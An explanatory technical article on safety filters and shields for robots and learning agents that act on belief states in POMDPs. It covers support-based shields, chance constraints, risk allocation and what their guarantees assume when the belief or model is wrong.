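# Shields and safety filters defined over belief states: what they guarantee when the belief may be wrong

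## What is a belief state, and what does a safety filter do with it?

A belief state is a probability distribution over the situations a machine might be in. Robots, vehicles and software agents need one when their sensors do not show the situation directly, for example when a camera misreads a scene, a position signal drifts, or a parked van hides what is behind it. A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes and blocks or changes the unsafe ones. A filter with no access to the true situation can only check actions against the belief, so any proof of safety is primarily about the belief.

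### Hidden states and observations

The standard model for this kind of problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The mathematics goes back to *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965), and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP lists the possible states of the system and its surroundings, the available actions and the possible observations. It also gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and of each observation in every state. The 1998 paper adds rewards for planning. A safety filter needs a list of states to avoid.

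The controller receives only observations, not the state itself. The observations can be raw sensor readings or the labels that a neural network assigns to camera images. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, treat the camera and the network together as one noisy sensor, described by a table that gives the probability of each label in each true state. They therefore don't need to model images, but their method depends heavily on the table's accuracy.

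A belief state is a probability distribution over the states the system might be in. A controller that remembers only its latest observation will act the same way in every place that looks alike. Remembering the most probable state is better, but it discards the uncertainty. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor of an office building. A single best guess would leave out one of those floors, so they keep the whole distribution. They show that a properly computed belief is a "sufficient statistic", meaning that further detail about past actions and observations would add no information about the current state. The controller can therefore drop its history and keep only the belief.

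After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o)

The sum over all old states s gives the predicted probability of s′ before accounting for the new observation, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The factor O(o | s′) then weights each state s′ by how likely it was to produce the observation o. Dividing by Pr(o), the total of these weighted values, makes the probabilities add up to one again.

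Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a corridor of four squares. The robot can recognise the third square, which is the goal, but the other three look identical. It starts with probability 1/3 on each of those three and tries to move east, which succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west. It does not see the goal, which rules out the third square, so the new belief is 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After another move east, again with no goal in sight, the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.736.

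### A robot at a crossing

From here on, we use a smaller example, in which a robot waits at a crossing that is either clear or blocked. Before the robot looks, each state has probability 0.5. Its sensor reports "clear" or "blocked" and is right 90% of the time in both states. The crossing does not change while the robot waits, so the prediction step does not change the belief. Errors in successive readings are independent.

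Suppose the first reading is "clear". A blocked crossing produces that reading with probability 0.1 and a clear one with probability 0.9, so the belief in "blocked" becomes 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1. Each further reading updates the belief in the same way. The last column shows the result of a filter that lets the robot cross only if the belief in "blocked" is at most 1%.

| Readings so far | Belief in "blocked" | Robot may cross? |
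|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | no |
| clear | 0.1 | no |
| clear, clear | 1/82 (1.2%) | no |
| clear, clear, clear | 1/730 (0.14%) | yes |
| clear, clear, clear, blocked | 1/82 (1.2%) | no |

Each "clear" divides the odds of a blocked crossing by nine and each "blocked" multiplies them by nine, so only the difference between the two counts matters. The same is true in the best-known POMDP example, the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent listens at two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and each time it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. The best long-run policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If it hears correctly only 65% of the time, the required difference rises to five. The amount of evidence needed depends on the sensor's accuracy, which the designer has to know in advance.

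### The same update for continuous quantities

Position and speed take a continuum of values, and a table of states no longer works. The usual substitute is a Gaussian belief, a bell curve that two quantities describe completely: a mean, which is the best estimate, and a covariance, which is the spread around it. The Kalman filter runs the Bayes update on these two. (It is a filter in the statistician's sense, an estimator, and blocks nothing.)

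Between measurements, the Kalman filter moves the mean according to the dynamics and adjusts the covariance, adding spread for disturbances such as wind. When a measurement arrives, the filter computes the innovation, the difference between the measured and predicted values, and shifts the mean by a fraction of that difference. This fraction, called the gain, is large when the belief is uncertain and the sensor is precise. Suppose a robot estimates that it is 2.0 m from a wall, with a standard deviation of 20 cm, and a range finder with a standard deviation of 10 cm reads 1.9 m. The gain is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8, so the mean moves to 1.92 m and the standard deviation falls to about 9 cm.

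A reading of 1.0 m would have been very unexpected. It would have moved the mean to 1.2 m, but the new standard deviation would still have been 9 cm, because its formula does not include the innovation (the difference between the reading and its predicted value). A Kalman filter's standard deviation can therefore shrink even as evidence against its model accumulates.

The Gaussian belief is exact only for linear systems with Gaussian noise. For nonlinear robots, Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, use the common method of replacing the dynamics and the sensor model with linear approximations around the current mean. They acknowledge that the resulting belief only approximates the true one.

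### Safety filters and shields

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines a safety filter as an automatic process that monitors a system while it runs and modifies the intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. It distinguishes the failure set, the states the system must never enter, from the safe set, the states from which the system can avoid the failure set forever. A drone flying at a wall too fast to brake in time has left the safe set before it crashes, so a filter that checked only for crashes would act too late.

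If the filter can read the state, it should ideally allow every action that keeps the next state inside the largest possible safe set and override the rest. The designer can then pair it with any planner or learned policy. Small safe sets are easy to find but not very useful. For example, a robot that never moves causes no collisions, but Hsu and colleagues point out that some customers may not want it.

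Shields are safety filters for finite models. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* describes a shield as a system that watches a learning agent's actions and corrects only those that would violate a formal specification. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of installing one. A post-shield stands between the agent and the environment and replaces unsafe actions. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. When no action is safe, the list is empty and the system is stuck. The practical remedy, according to the paper, is to lower the safety requirement if possible. The robot at the crossing avoids this problem as long as it can wait, but it may not be able to wait once it is halfway across.

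### Why the best estimate is not enough

Much of this theory assumes that the filter receives the true state. If it is given the estimator's best guess as a shortcut, it can allow an unsafe action even when every component works as designed. At the crossing, the best guess after one "clear" reading is that the way is clear, so the filter lets the robot go, but one time in ten the crossing is blocked.

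Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, give two reasons why the shortcut is unsound. By the time the estimate reaches the edge of the safe set and the filter intervenes, the true state may already be outside the set. The estimation error also keeps changing as new measurements and disturbances come in, so a margin that covers it now may be too small a second later.

In one of their simulations, a car drives away from a radio beacon that supplies its position, and the measurements get noisier with distance. No outside disturbance acts on the car, so only estimation error can cause a collision. Without a filter, the car hit the obstacle in 93.4% of 2,000 runs. With a filter that treated the estimate as exact, it still hit the obstacle in 61.3%, because the filter engaged too late. Adding a constant margin, sized to the typical uncertainty near the obstacle, reduced collisions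 to 0.15%. In a second simulation, a quadrotor flew in worst-case wind with a filter that also treated the estimate as exact, and it collided in 70.8% of runs.

These scenarios are deliberately harsh. The car's own controller steers it through the obstacle, so the collision rates don't show how often real robots crash. Adding a margin for uncertainty removed nearly all the collisions. The car, the noise and the underlying safe set were the same with and without the margin, so the margin caused the drop.

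### What a filter can check instead

A filter can account for uncertainty by using the set of states that are still possible, called the belief support. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) build shields on this set in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. They call it a strong assumption that a designer knows the transition and observation probabilities, and their shield requires only a model of which transitions and observations are possible. It allows an action if every possible result lies in a winning region, from which some policy can still meet the requirement with certainty. At the crossing, this rule is too strict to be useful. The sensor is sometimes wrong, so "blocked" stays in the support even after a thousand "clear" readings, and the robot waits forever.

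The 1% rule in the table is a chance constraint, meaning that it limits the probability of harm. Scarbro and Mangal show how to get such a constraint from an ordinary shield, which assumes the agent has perfect perception. They add up the probability that the belief assigns to the states where that shield would allow the action, then compare the total with a threshold. For the action "cross", the total is 0.9 after one "clear" reading, 0.988 after two and 0.9986 after three, so a threshold of 0.99 allows crossing only after the third reading.

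Such a rule checks the current belief. A filter can also define a safe region in the space of beliefs and require the belief to stay there as it changes. Vahs and colleagues give the example of a drone that must have at least a 90% probability of being on the near side of a wall at position 2. The safe beliefs are those whose mean is at least 1.28 standard deviations short of the wall. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean can be at most 1.87, and with 0.5 it can be at most 1.36. The belief can leave this region even when the drone is not moving, because the standard deviation can grow if the drone loses its position signal.

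The difference also applies at the crossing. Suppose the robot gets one more reading when it is halfway over. After three "clear" readings, the belief in "blocked" is 1/730. A single "blocked" reading, which a clear crossing produces one time in ten, raises it to 1/82, which is outside the permitted region. A filter that has to keep the belief below 1% throughout would wait for a fourth "clear" before letting the robot cross.

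### The computed probability and the frequency of harm

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent that plans over beliefs can seem to be rewarded "for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the state estimator comes from a correct model of the world, so the belief gives the true probability of each state. A safety filter over beliefs relies on the same assumption, since it allows an action when the action is safe according to the belief.

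That answer depends on the model being correct. If the sensor at the crossing is right 80% of the time but the controller still assumes 90%, then after three "clear" readings the controller still computes a 1/730 probability that the crossing is blocked and lets the robot cross. The crossing is actually blocked in 1 out of 65 such cases, or about 1.5%. The robot therefore drives into blocked crossings more often than the filter's 1% limit allows, even though the filter enforced that limit perfectly on the computed probability.

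Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model of the world. Vahs and colleagues leave the mismatch between the modelled and the true belief to future work, and Paudel and Borquez's guarantee assumes that the estimator's covariance is the true one. The same caveat applies to filters that act on the internal state of a learned world model, where a safe and an unsafe situation can look identical. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) warns that a certificate on that internal state does not automatically certify the real system. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists fresh state estimates "with justified uncertainty bounds" among the things a safety filter needs. The assumptions in each kind of filter's proof determine how far the frequency of harm can differ from the computed probability, and what could justify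 those uncertainty bounds.

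## How does a shield work if it tracks only which states are possible?

A shield that tracks only the belief support keeps a list of the states that are still possible, without their probabilities, and allows an action only if it is safe from every state on the list. Its safety proof therefore still holds under some modelling errors that invalidate the guarantee of a filter with a probability threshold, such as assuming a sensor is right 90% of the time when it is right only 80% of the time. The drawback is that the shield blocks an action over a one-in-a-million danger just as it would over a likely one.

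### Updating the set of possible states

The update follows the same two steps as Bayes' rule, without the numbers. For a current support B, an action a and an observation z, the new support is

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0 }

The shield first collects every state that the action could lead to from any state in B. It then removes the states that could not have produced the observation. Both steps require only the graph of the POMDP, meaning a list of which transitions and observations are possible.

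In Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor, each time the agent moves east and does not see the goal, its belief shifts towards the fourth square. The support does not change, because all three non-goal squares are still possible.

A support shrinks only when an observation rules out a state, so which errors a sensor can make matters more than how often it makes them. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) simulates an underwater vehicle on a grid whose position sensor is often wrong, but never by more than one cell. Each reading leaves at most five possible cells. A sensor that can produce any reading in any state rules out no states, even if it is almost always right.

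### Why the probabilities do not matter

Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, developed the method that most of these shields use. The agent must enter a bad state with probability zero and reach a goal state with probability one. A policy is winning if it meets both requirements, and a belief is winning if some policy wins from it. Whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, the set of states to which it assigns nonzero probability.

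Suppose a policy chooses actions from past actions and observations. Let p(s) be the probability that it ever enters a bad state when it starts in s. If it starts from belief b, that probability is Σ b(s) p(s). No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if p(s) is zero for every state in the support of b (the states with b(s) > 0), however small b(s) is. By the same reasoning, the policy reaches the goal with probability one only if it does so from every state in the support.

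The argument fails for any limit between zero and one. At the crossing, a belief that assigns "blocked" a probability of 1/730 has the same support as one that assigns it 1/2, but only the first is under a 1% limit.

If a support is winning, so is every subset of it, because the same policy still works when fewer states are possible. A shield can therefore save memory by storing only the largest winning supports. But combining two winning supports can produce a losing one. In the tiger problem, an agent that knows the tiger is on the left can safely open the right door, and vice versa. An agent that must open a door but hasn't ruled out either side has no winning policy, because listening never rules one out.

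The support is enough for reaching a goal while avoiding bad states, but some more complicated requirements need more memory than it provides. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, studied requirements such as "from some point on, never leave this set of states". They found a case in which an agent with finite memory can meet such a requirement but an agent that acts on the support alone cannot.

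### Computing a winning region

The textbook approach builds a second model in which each state is a belief support, the set of states in the first model that the agent might be in. An action leads from one support to each support that could result, depending on the next observation. The agent always knows its current support, so the second model is fully observable and standard algorithms apply.

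The algorithm first deletes every support that contains a bad state. It then deletes supports in which every action could lead outside the remaining set, and supports from which no safe path leads to the goal. Each deletion can remove a successor that another support depended on, so the algorithm repeats these checks until nothing changes. The remaining supports form the largest possible winning region.

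The shield permits an action if every support that could result is in the region. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) gives the example of a robot on a slippery grid, where each move covers one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The robot is in either the second or the third cell of the top row, and an obstacle is in the fifth. From the third cell, a move east could slide the robot into the obstacle. The shield therefore blocks "east", although the move would be safe from the second cell.

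The difficulty is that n states can have up to 2ⁿ supports. When Junges and colleagues gave the second model to an existing verification tool, it finished only 3 of 12 test problems within 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. Their method grows the region outwards from the goal without building that model. It uses a Boolean satisfiability solver, a program that searches for true-or-false assignments meeting a list of conditions, to look for a simple winning policy that chooses each action from the latest observation alone. Every support from which this policy wins joins the region. The solver then looks for another simple policy, which can finish by switching to one already found.

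Switching matters because policies that look only at the latest observation are often not enough. In a small maze from the paper, three cells look identical. The robot has to go south from one of them to reach the goal, but going south from either of the other two is fatal. If the robot might be in either of those two, no such policy can win. Once the solver has a winning policy for the top of the maze, it can add the plan "go north, then follow that policy".

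This method finished all 12 problems, taking from 2 seconds to about 12 minutes. One of them had only 816 states but roughly 10²⁶ supports. The method can miss part of the largest region, though it did not seem to on these problems. Every intermediate region is valid, so a designer can stop early and accept a stricter shield. In a problem with patrolling robots, the method took 40 seconds to find a region that covered the starting point, which contained about 7 × 10¹⁰ supports. The full run took 745 seconds and found a region with about 3 × 10¹⁷ supports.

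### Why the requirement includes a goal

If a requirement only lists states to avoid, a shield can satisfy it by blocking every action, because an agent that cannot act never enters a bad state. Carr and colleagues warn that shields built from such requirements can leave the agent stuck. Suppose a robot enters a one-way lane that ends at a barrier. It may be able to wait there forever, which satisfies "never collide" but accomplishes nothing useful. If it cannot wait, the shield has to block all its remaining actions.

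Requiring the agent to reach a goal prevents both outcomes. Junges and colleagues call a region deadlock-free if every support in it has at least one action that is sure to stay inside, and productive if every support has a safe path to the goal. A productive region is deadlock-free because an agent with no allowed action cannot reach the goal. The lane is therefore outside the productive region, and the shield stops the robot at its entrance. If the requirement is only to avoid bad states, the designer has to require a deadlock-free region separately.

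The shield keeps the goal reachable but does not steer the agent towards it. The agent reaches the goal with probability one if it keeps trying every allowed action in the supports it keeps returning to. Choosing actions at random meets this condition. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. In one pursuit game that Carr and colleagues tested, an agent choosing randomly among the allowed actions reached the exit in only 8% of episodes.

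At the crossing, "blocked" never leaves the support, so an avoid-only shield keeps the robot waiting forever. If the requirement also includes reaching the far side, the algorithm deletes the starting support, because crossing risks a collision and waiting leads back to the same support. The designer then learns before deployment that no policy can meet the requirement. The same computation returns an empty winning region on TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing benchmark. Shields that use conformal prediction avoid this by excluding unlikely states at a chosen error rate, but they give up certainty.

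### Tests on learning and planning agents

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, so without a shield they have to cause some accidents before they learn to avoid them. Carr and colleagues tested shields on five learning algorithms in six simulated grid worlds, with tasks such as dodging patrols or crossing terrain on a limited battery. Each shield took between 2 seconds and 3 minutes to compute. For one algorithm, REINFORCE, they counted the episodes in which the agent broke the safety requirement and averaged the counts over the six worlds. In two of the settings, they removed the shield after 1,000 of the 5,000 training episodes, either at once or gradually.

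| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues also gave some agents the support as an extra input but no shield. This often sped up learning, but it did not make the agents safe. In a maze with hidden traps, one such agent moved south and hit a trap, although one of its possible positions was next to that trap. It was maximising its average reward and estimated the value of going south at 784, against 733 for the best alternative. Another unshielded agent received the observation, the support and the shield's list of recommended actions, and still earned much less reward than a shielded agent that saw only the observation. Carr and colleagues compare these agents by reward and do not give a separate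 count of their violations.

The theorem predicts the zeros in the table. The shield and the simulation used the same graph, so these experiments don't test what happens when the graph is wrong. They show that the shield is practical to compute and that an agent can still learn under it. In the maze, a random agent without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a random agent with a shield reached the exit after about 47 steps.

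Ajdarów and colleagues built shields for agents that must never run out of energy. For every set of possible states and every action, their shield stores the lowest battery level at which the action is still safe. They combined it with a planner that simulates many possible futures before each move. On a 20 × 20 grid, an underwater vehicle ran out of energy in 94 of 100 runs without the shield and in none with it.

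The benefit was much smaller for an electric car in Manhattan. Without a shield, the car ran out of energy in only 1 of 100 runs and reached its destination in 56. With the shield, it never ran out but reached its destination in only 50. The difference could be chance, but Ajdarów and colleagues attribute it to a fast route that the shield forbids because it carries a small risk. Carr and colleagues saw a similar effect in very short episodes, where an unshielded rover that risked running out of fuel sometimes did better than a shielded one that kept turning back to recharge.

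### Larger models

Deciding whether a belief is winning is EXPTIME-complete, so an algorithm can always do it in time exponential in the size of the model, but no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case. The corresponding question for other probabilities, such as whether some policy succeeds with probability at least 99%, is harder. Chatterjee and colleagues list it as undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it for every model, even if the controller has finite memory.

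In practice, the number of states poorly predicts how long a shield takes to compute. Ajdarów and colleagues needed 494 seconds to compute the shield for their 400-state grid but only 65 seconds for their Manhattan model, which has 22,434 states. In that model, the car knows its location and only the traffic level is hidden, so each observation leaves about three possible states.

For larger problems, researchers divide the model into parts. Sheng and colleagues divide a grid into rooms and compute a winning region for each. They start with the room that contains the goal, then use the winning cells just inside it as goals for the neighbouring rooms, and continue outwards. Their largest problem, in which a robot inspects rocks, had 1.2 million states. Computing one region for the whole model exceeded the one-hour limit, but the divided version finished. In ten runs, the shielded robot never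 entered an unsafe state, compared with an average of 1.9 times per run without a shield.

Dividing the model can make the shield stricter than necessary. If the only safe route from a cell goes back through the previous room, the room-by-room method may miss it and treat the cell as losing. The average return in the largest problem also fell from 1,008 without a shield to 540 with the better of the two divided shields.

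Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, compute a separate shield for each part of the model and allow an action only if every shield allows it. They prove that this is safe if the parts together cover every state and every possible starting state. Computing the shields for a maze with 101 states took 55 seconds, compared with 598 seconds for a single shield. A pursuit problem with 49,235 states took about 77 minutes, while the single shield did not finish within 10⁵ seconds (about 28 hours). Where they list both model sizes, the gain in size is smaller than the two orders of magnitude they describe. In the pursuit problem, the largest version a single shield could handle had 9,690 states, so the gain was about fivefold.

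Agents with divided shields also had no violations, but they learned somewhat more slowly. During training, 75% of their runs succeeded, compared with 90% under a single shield and 25% without one. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs.

### Which modelling errors are harmless

Carr and colleagues (2022) prove two theorems about shields computed from an imperfect model. Let T be the true transition probabilities and T′ those in the model.

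- If the requirement includes a goal, the shield is valid for the real system when T(s, a, s′) > 0 exactly if T′(s, a, s′) > 0. The probabilities can be wrong, but the graph has to be right.
- If the requirement only lists states to avoid, it is enough that T(s, a, s′) > 0 implies T′(s, a, s′) > 0. The model may include transitions that never happen, but it may not omit any that do.

The formal definition in the 2022 paper states this condition correctly. The sentence introducing the paper's second theorem reverses it, as does a formula in the 2025 paper on compositional shields. An extra transition in the model adds states to the support, which makes the shield more cautious. A missing transition can remove the true state from the support, and the shield then no longer protects the system in that state. Extra transitions are a problem only when there is a goal, because the model might contain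 a path to it that the real system lacks.

Both theorems let the transition model vary but assume that the observation model is correct. The same reasoning seems to apply to sensors, because the update formula only checks whether O(z | s′) is zero. Junges and colleagues also mention a standard way to rewrite a noisy sensor as an exact one by making the reading part of the state. The sensor's probabilities then become transition probabilities, which the theorems cover. If the sensor at the crossing is right 80% of the time instead of 90%, the support shield makes the same decisions.

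### What a missing transition does

Suppose the designer wrongly assumes that a blocked crossing can never produce the reading "clear". The first "clear" reading then removes "blocked" from the support, and the shield lets the robot cross. With the real sensor, one in ten of the crossings allowed this way is blocked. The 1% rule with correct probabilities would have required three "clear" readings, so this small error in the graph makes the shield more dangerous than the 1% rule, even though the shield is the stricter method.

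A missing transition can cause the same failure. Suppose a signal light turns on only when the crossing is clear. Seeing it on has reduced the support to "clear", and the model contains no transition from "clear" to "blocked". The light goes off, and then a van stops on the crossing. The ordinary sensor now reports "blocked", but it can also do so when the crossing is clear, so the support stays the same however many times the report is repeated.

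Approximations in the software can also drop a state. The planner that Sheng and colleagues use represents the belief by a sample of states, initially 10,000, which may miss an unlikely but dangerous one. They acknowledge this risk and rely on the sample being large enough. Ajdarów and colleagues avoid it by having the shield track the exact support separately from the planner's sample.

Data alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. A transition that happens once in 10,000 steps has a 90% chance of not appearing in a record of 1,000 steps, so a designer who builds the graph from such a record would probably leave it out. For an avoid-only shield, the safe choice is to include every transition that physics does not exclude, but each addition enlarges the supports and leaves fewer actions allowed.

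If transitions missing from the model are rare, the shield still limits the probability of harm. The safety proof holds until one of them occurs, because everything that happens before then is possible in the model. If the chance of a missing transition is at most ε in each step, the probability of harm within N steps is at most Nε, or 10% for 1,000 steps and ε = 1/10,000. To use this bound, the designer needs a reliable value for ε, although the support shield was supposed to make such probabilities unnecessary.

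## How does a filter limit the probability of harm?

A filter with a chance constraint must keep the probability of harm at or below a chosen level δ, so it can treat an unlikely danger differently from a likely one. The designer also has to choose the period to which δ applies, because a 1% limit on each step gives much weaker protection than a 1% limit on a whole journey.

### The margin in front of a wall

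Suppose a robot must stay on one side of a flat wall. Its belief about the distance to the wall is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, and a true distance of zero or less means a collision. The probability of a collision is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, gives a value below x. This probability is at most δ exactly when

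m ≥ z σ, where Φ(−z) = δ

The estimated distance must therefore be at least z standard deviations, where z is 1.28 for a 10% limit, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. If the standard deviation is 9 cm, a robot under a 1% limit has to keep its estimated distance above about 21 cm.

Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, use the same conversion for states with several coordinates. If the safe side of the wall is the region where h·x ≤ g, then h·x has mean h·x̄ and variance hᵀΣh, where x̄ is the estimated state and Σ its covariance. The condition becomes

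h·x̄ ≤ g − z √(hᵀΣh)

This formula uses only the uncertainty perpendicular to the wall, so a robot that does not know how far along a corridor it is can still drive close to the side wall.

The conversion is exact only for a flat boundary and a Gaussian belief. Ono and colleagues approximate an obstacle by a polygon, choose one of its edges and require the vehicle to be beyond that edge with high enough probability. This is stricter than necessary, because a vehicle that is not beyond the chosen edge may still be clear of the obstacle. Some barrier functions use the same Gaussian margin. In all of these methods, the margin is too small if σ is too small.

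### Four promises that sound alike

The table shows what a 1% limit allows over a run of 100 steps, depending on what the limit applies to.

| What the 1% limit applies to | Highest possible probability of harm within 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Harm at each step | 100% |
| Harm at each step, given safety so far | 63% |
| Harm at any time in the run | 1% |
| Harm in a run, averaged over many kinds of run | 1% on average, but up to 100% in some kinds |

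If the risk at each step is at most 1% given that the run has been safe so far, the probability of harm within 100 steps is at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is the exact probability if every step carries an independent 1% risk. A 1% limit on each step that ignores whether the run has been safe so far gives a weaker guarantee. By Boole's inequality, also called the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the sum is 100%, so the bound doesn't rule out certain harm. For example, if one run in a hundred crashes at the first step, a different one at the second, and so on, every step meets the 1% limit but every run ends in a crash.

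The 1% rule at the crossing applies to the belief just before the robot moves, so it limits the probability of harm given what has happened so far. After three "clear" readings, the risk is 1/730 per crossing, which gives a 13% chance of at least one collision over 100 separate crossings. To keep the total below 1%, the designer can limit the risk of each crossing to 0.01%, and the robot then needs five "clear" readings in a row instead of three.

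A limit on the average probability of failure can still allow a high probability of failure in some situations. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) limits the probability of failure for a planning problem drawn at random from some distribution. If one room in a hundred is cluttered, a robot could fail in every cluttered room and still meet a 1% limit.

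Limits on average resource use have a related weakness. Suppose a vehicle's battery holds 100 units of energy, and 90% of trips need 40 units while 10% need 140. The average is 50, well within capacity, but one trip in ten fails. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) give this as the reason to directly limit the probability that a run uses more than the limit.

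### Dividing the risk among the steps

Users usually want a limit on the risk over the whole run, but that risk is hard to compute. The probability of staying safe at every step is an integral over all the positions together, and it has no closed form. Ono and colleagues avoid the integral with Boole's inequality. They give each constraint i its own risk limit δᵢ and require the limits to add up to no more than the total Δ. Each constraint then involves a single bell curve, so the planner can apply the margin formula to it.

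They describe earlier methods as either slow or too cautious. One enclosed the uncertainty in an ellipsoid, which was very conservative. Another, Particle Control, simulated many random samples and counted the failures. It becomes exact as the number of samples grows, but it is slow. Other researchers had already used Boole's inequality but gave every constraint an equal share of the risk.

Ono and colleagues let the optimiser choose the shares, a method they call risk allocation. They compare it to a racing driver who wants to finish quickly with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver takes most of the risk at the corner. Suppose there are only two constraints, one at a corner and one on a straight, with a total limit of 1% and σ of 10 cm. Equal shares of 0.5% require a margin of 25.8 cm at each. Giving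 the corner 0.9% and the straight 0.1% reduces the corner margin to 23.7 cm and increases the straight margin to 30.9 cm.

These differences are small because a bell curve has thin tails. Even dividing a 1% limit equally among 100 steps raises the margin only from 2.33 to 3.72 standard deviations. The robot therefore gives up little space to meet a much stricter limit, provided that large errors are as rare as the bell curve implies.

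Boole's inequality is exact if at most one constraint can fail in any run, so the true risk equals the limit Δ. If all N constraints always fail together, the true risk is only Δ/N. Ono and colleagues expect most problems to be close to the first case, and for independent constraints they estimate a true risk of about 0.99% under a 1% limit. Their expectation seems optimistic for short time steps, because a vehicle that is too close to a wall will probably still be too close a tenth of a second later. Halving the time step doubles the number of constraints but hardly changes the danger.

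The p-Sulu planner accepts separate risk limits for separate goals. In one scenario, a small aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, by way of a scenic area. The passengers accept a 1% chance of missing a timed goal but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The planner predicts how the covariance will grow and how steering corrections will limit that growth. The correction formula assumes that the controls never reach their physical limits, so the planner reserves part of the allowed risk for the chance that they do. The formula also uses the vehicle's actual state rather than an estimate, so the calculation covers an uncertain starting position and later disturbances, but not measurement errors during the flight.

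### Execution risk in a tree of beliefs

A POMDP planner has to account for future observations, because the robot will choose its later actions in response to them. It does this with a tree. The current belief is the root, each action leads to several possible observations, and each observation leads to a new belief. The execution risk of a belief, er(b), is the probability that harm occurs at any time from that belief to the end of the plan. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, analyse how planners compute it recursively. In a simplified notation,

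er(b) = r(b, a) + (1 − r(b, a)) × Σ Pr(z | b, a, no harm) er(b′)

r(b, a) is the probability that the planned action a causes harm immediately. To find the later risk, the planner removes the states in which harm has occurred, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and updates the resulting belief for each observation z. The sum is over these observations. The planner starts at the ends of the tree, where no later risk remains, and works back to the root.

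Removing the harmful cases prevents counting the same harm twice. Suppose the robot crosses after one "clear" reading, when the belief in "blocked" is 10%, and later crosses back. If the crossing is blocked, the robot collides on the way over. Otherwise the crossing is clear and stays clear, so the return trip adds no risk. The execution risk of the round trip is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 10%, whereas adding 10% for each direction would give 20%.

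Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) introduced RAO*, a planner that searches such a tree for the policy with the highest expected reward that meets the limit. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes how RAO* expands the tree a little at a time, using an estimate of future reward to decide where to look next and an estimate of future risk to remove branches that would break the limit. The risk estimate is never higher than the true risk, so this pruning cannot remove an acceptable branch.

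The pruning test allows a branch more risk when the branch is less likely. Suppose the risk limit at the crossing is 1%, measured before any reading. The readings "clear, clear" occur with probability 0.41, and the robot stays where it is after any other pair. The branch that follows two "clear" readings can then have a risk of up to 0.01 ÷ 0.41 = 2.4%. The risk of crossing is 1.2%, so the planner keeps the branch. If the robot instead crosses after a single "clear", which has probability 0.5, the limit for that branch is 2%. Its risk is 10%, so the planner removes it.

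Passing the test does not prove that a branch is safe, because the risk estimate may be too low. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example in which RAO* stops before its search reaches one dangerous state and counts that state's risk as zero. The resulting policy has an estimated risk of 1/4, below the limit of 2/3, but its true risk is 3/4. A robot with a deadline for each decision may also have to stop its search early.

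Completing the search can take too long. *Vulcan* (2018) notes that RAO* is fast when it has good estimates, but that these are hard to design for an unfamiliar environment. In the worst case, RAO* has to recompute the best policy every time it adds states to the tree, and may examine every possible policy.

### What no algorithm can decide

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Related Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2003) that no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold when a run has no fixed end. This holds even if the agent receives no observations and only chooses a sequence of actions.

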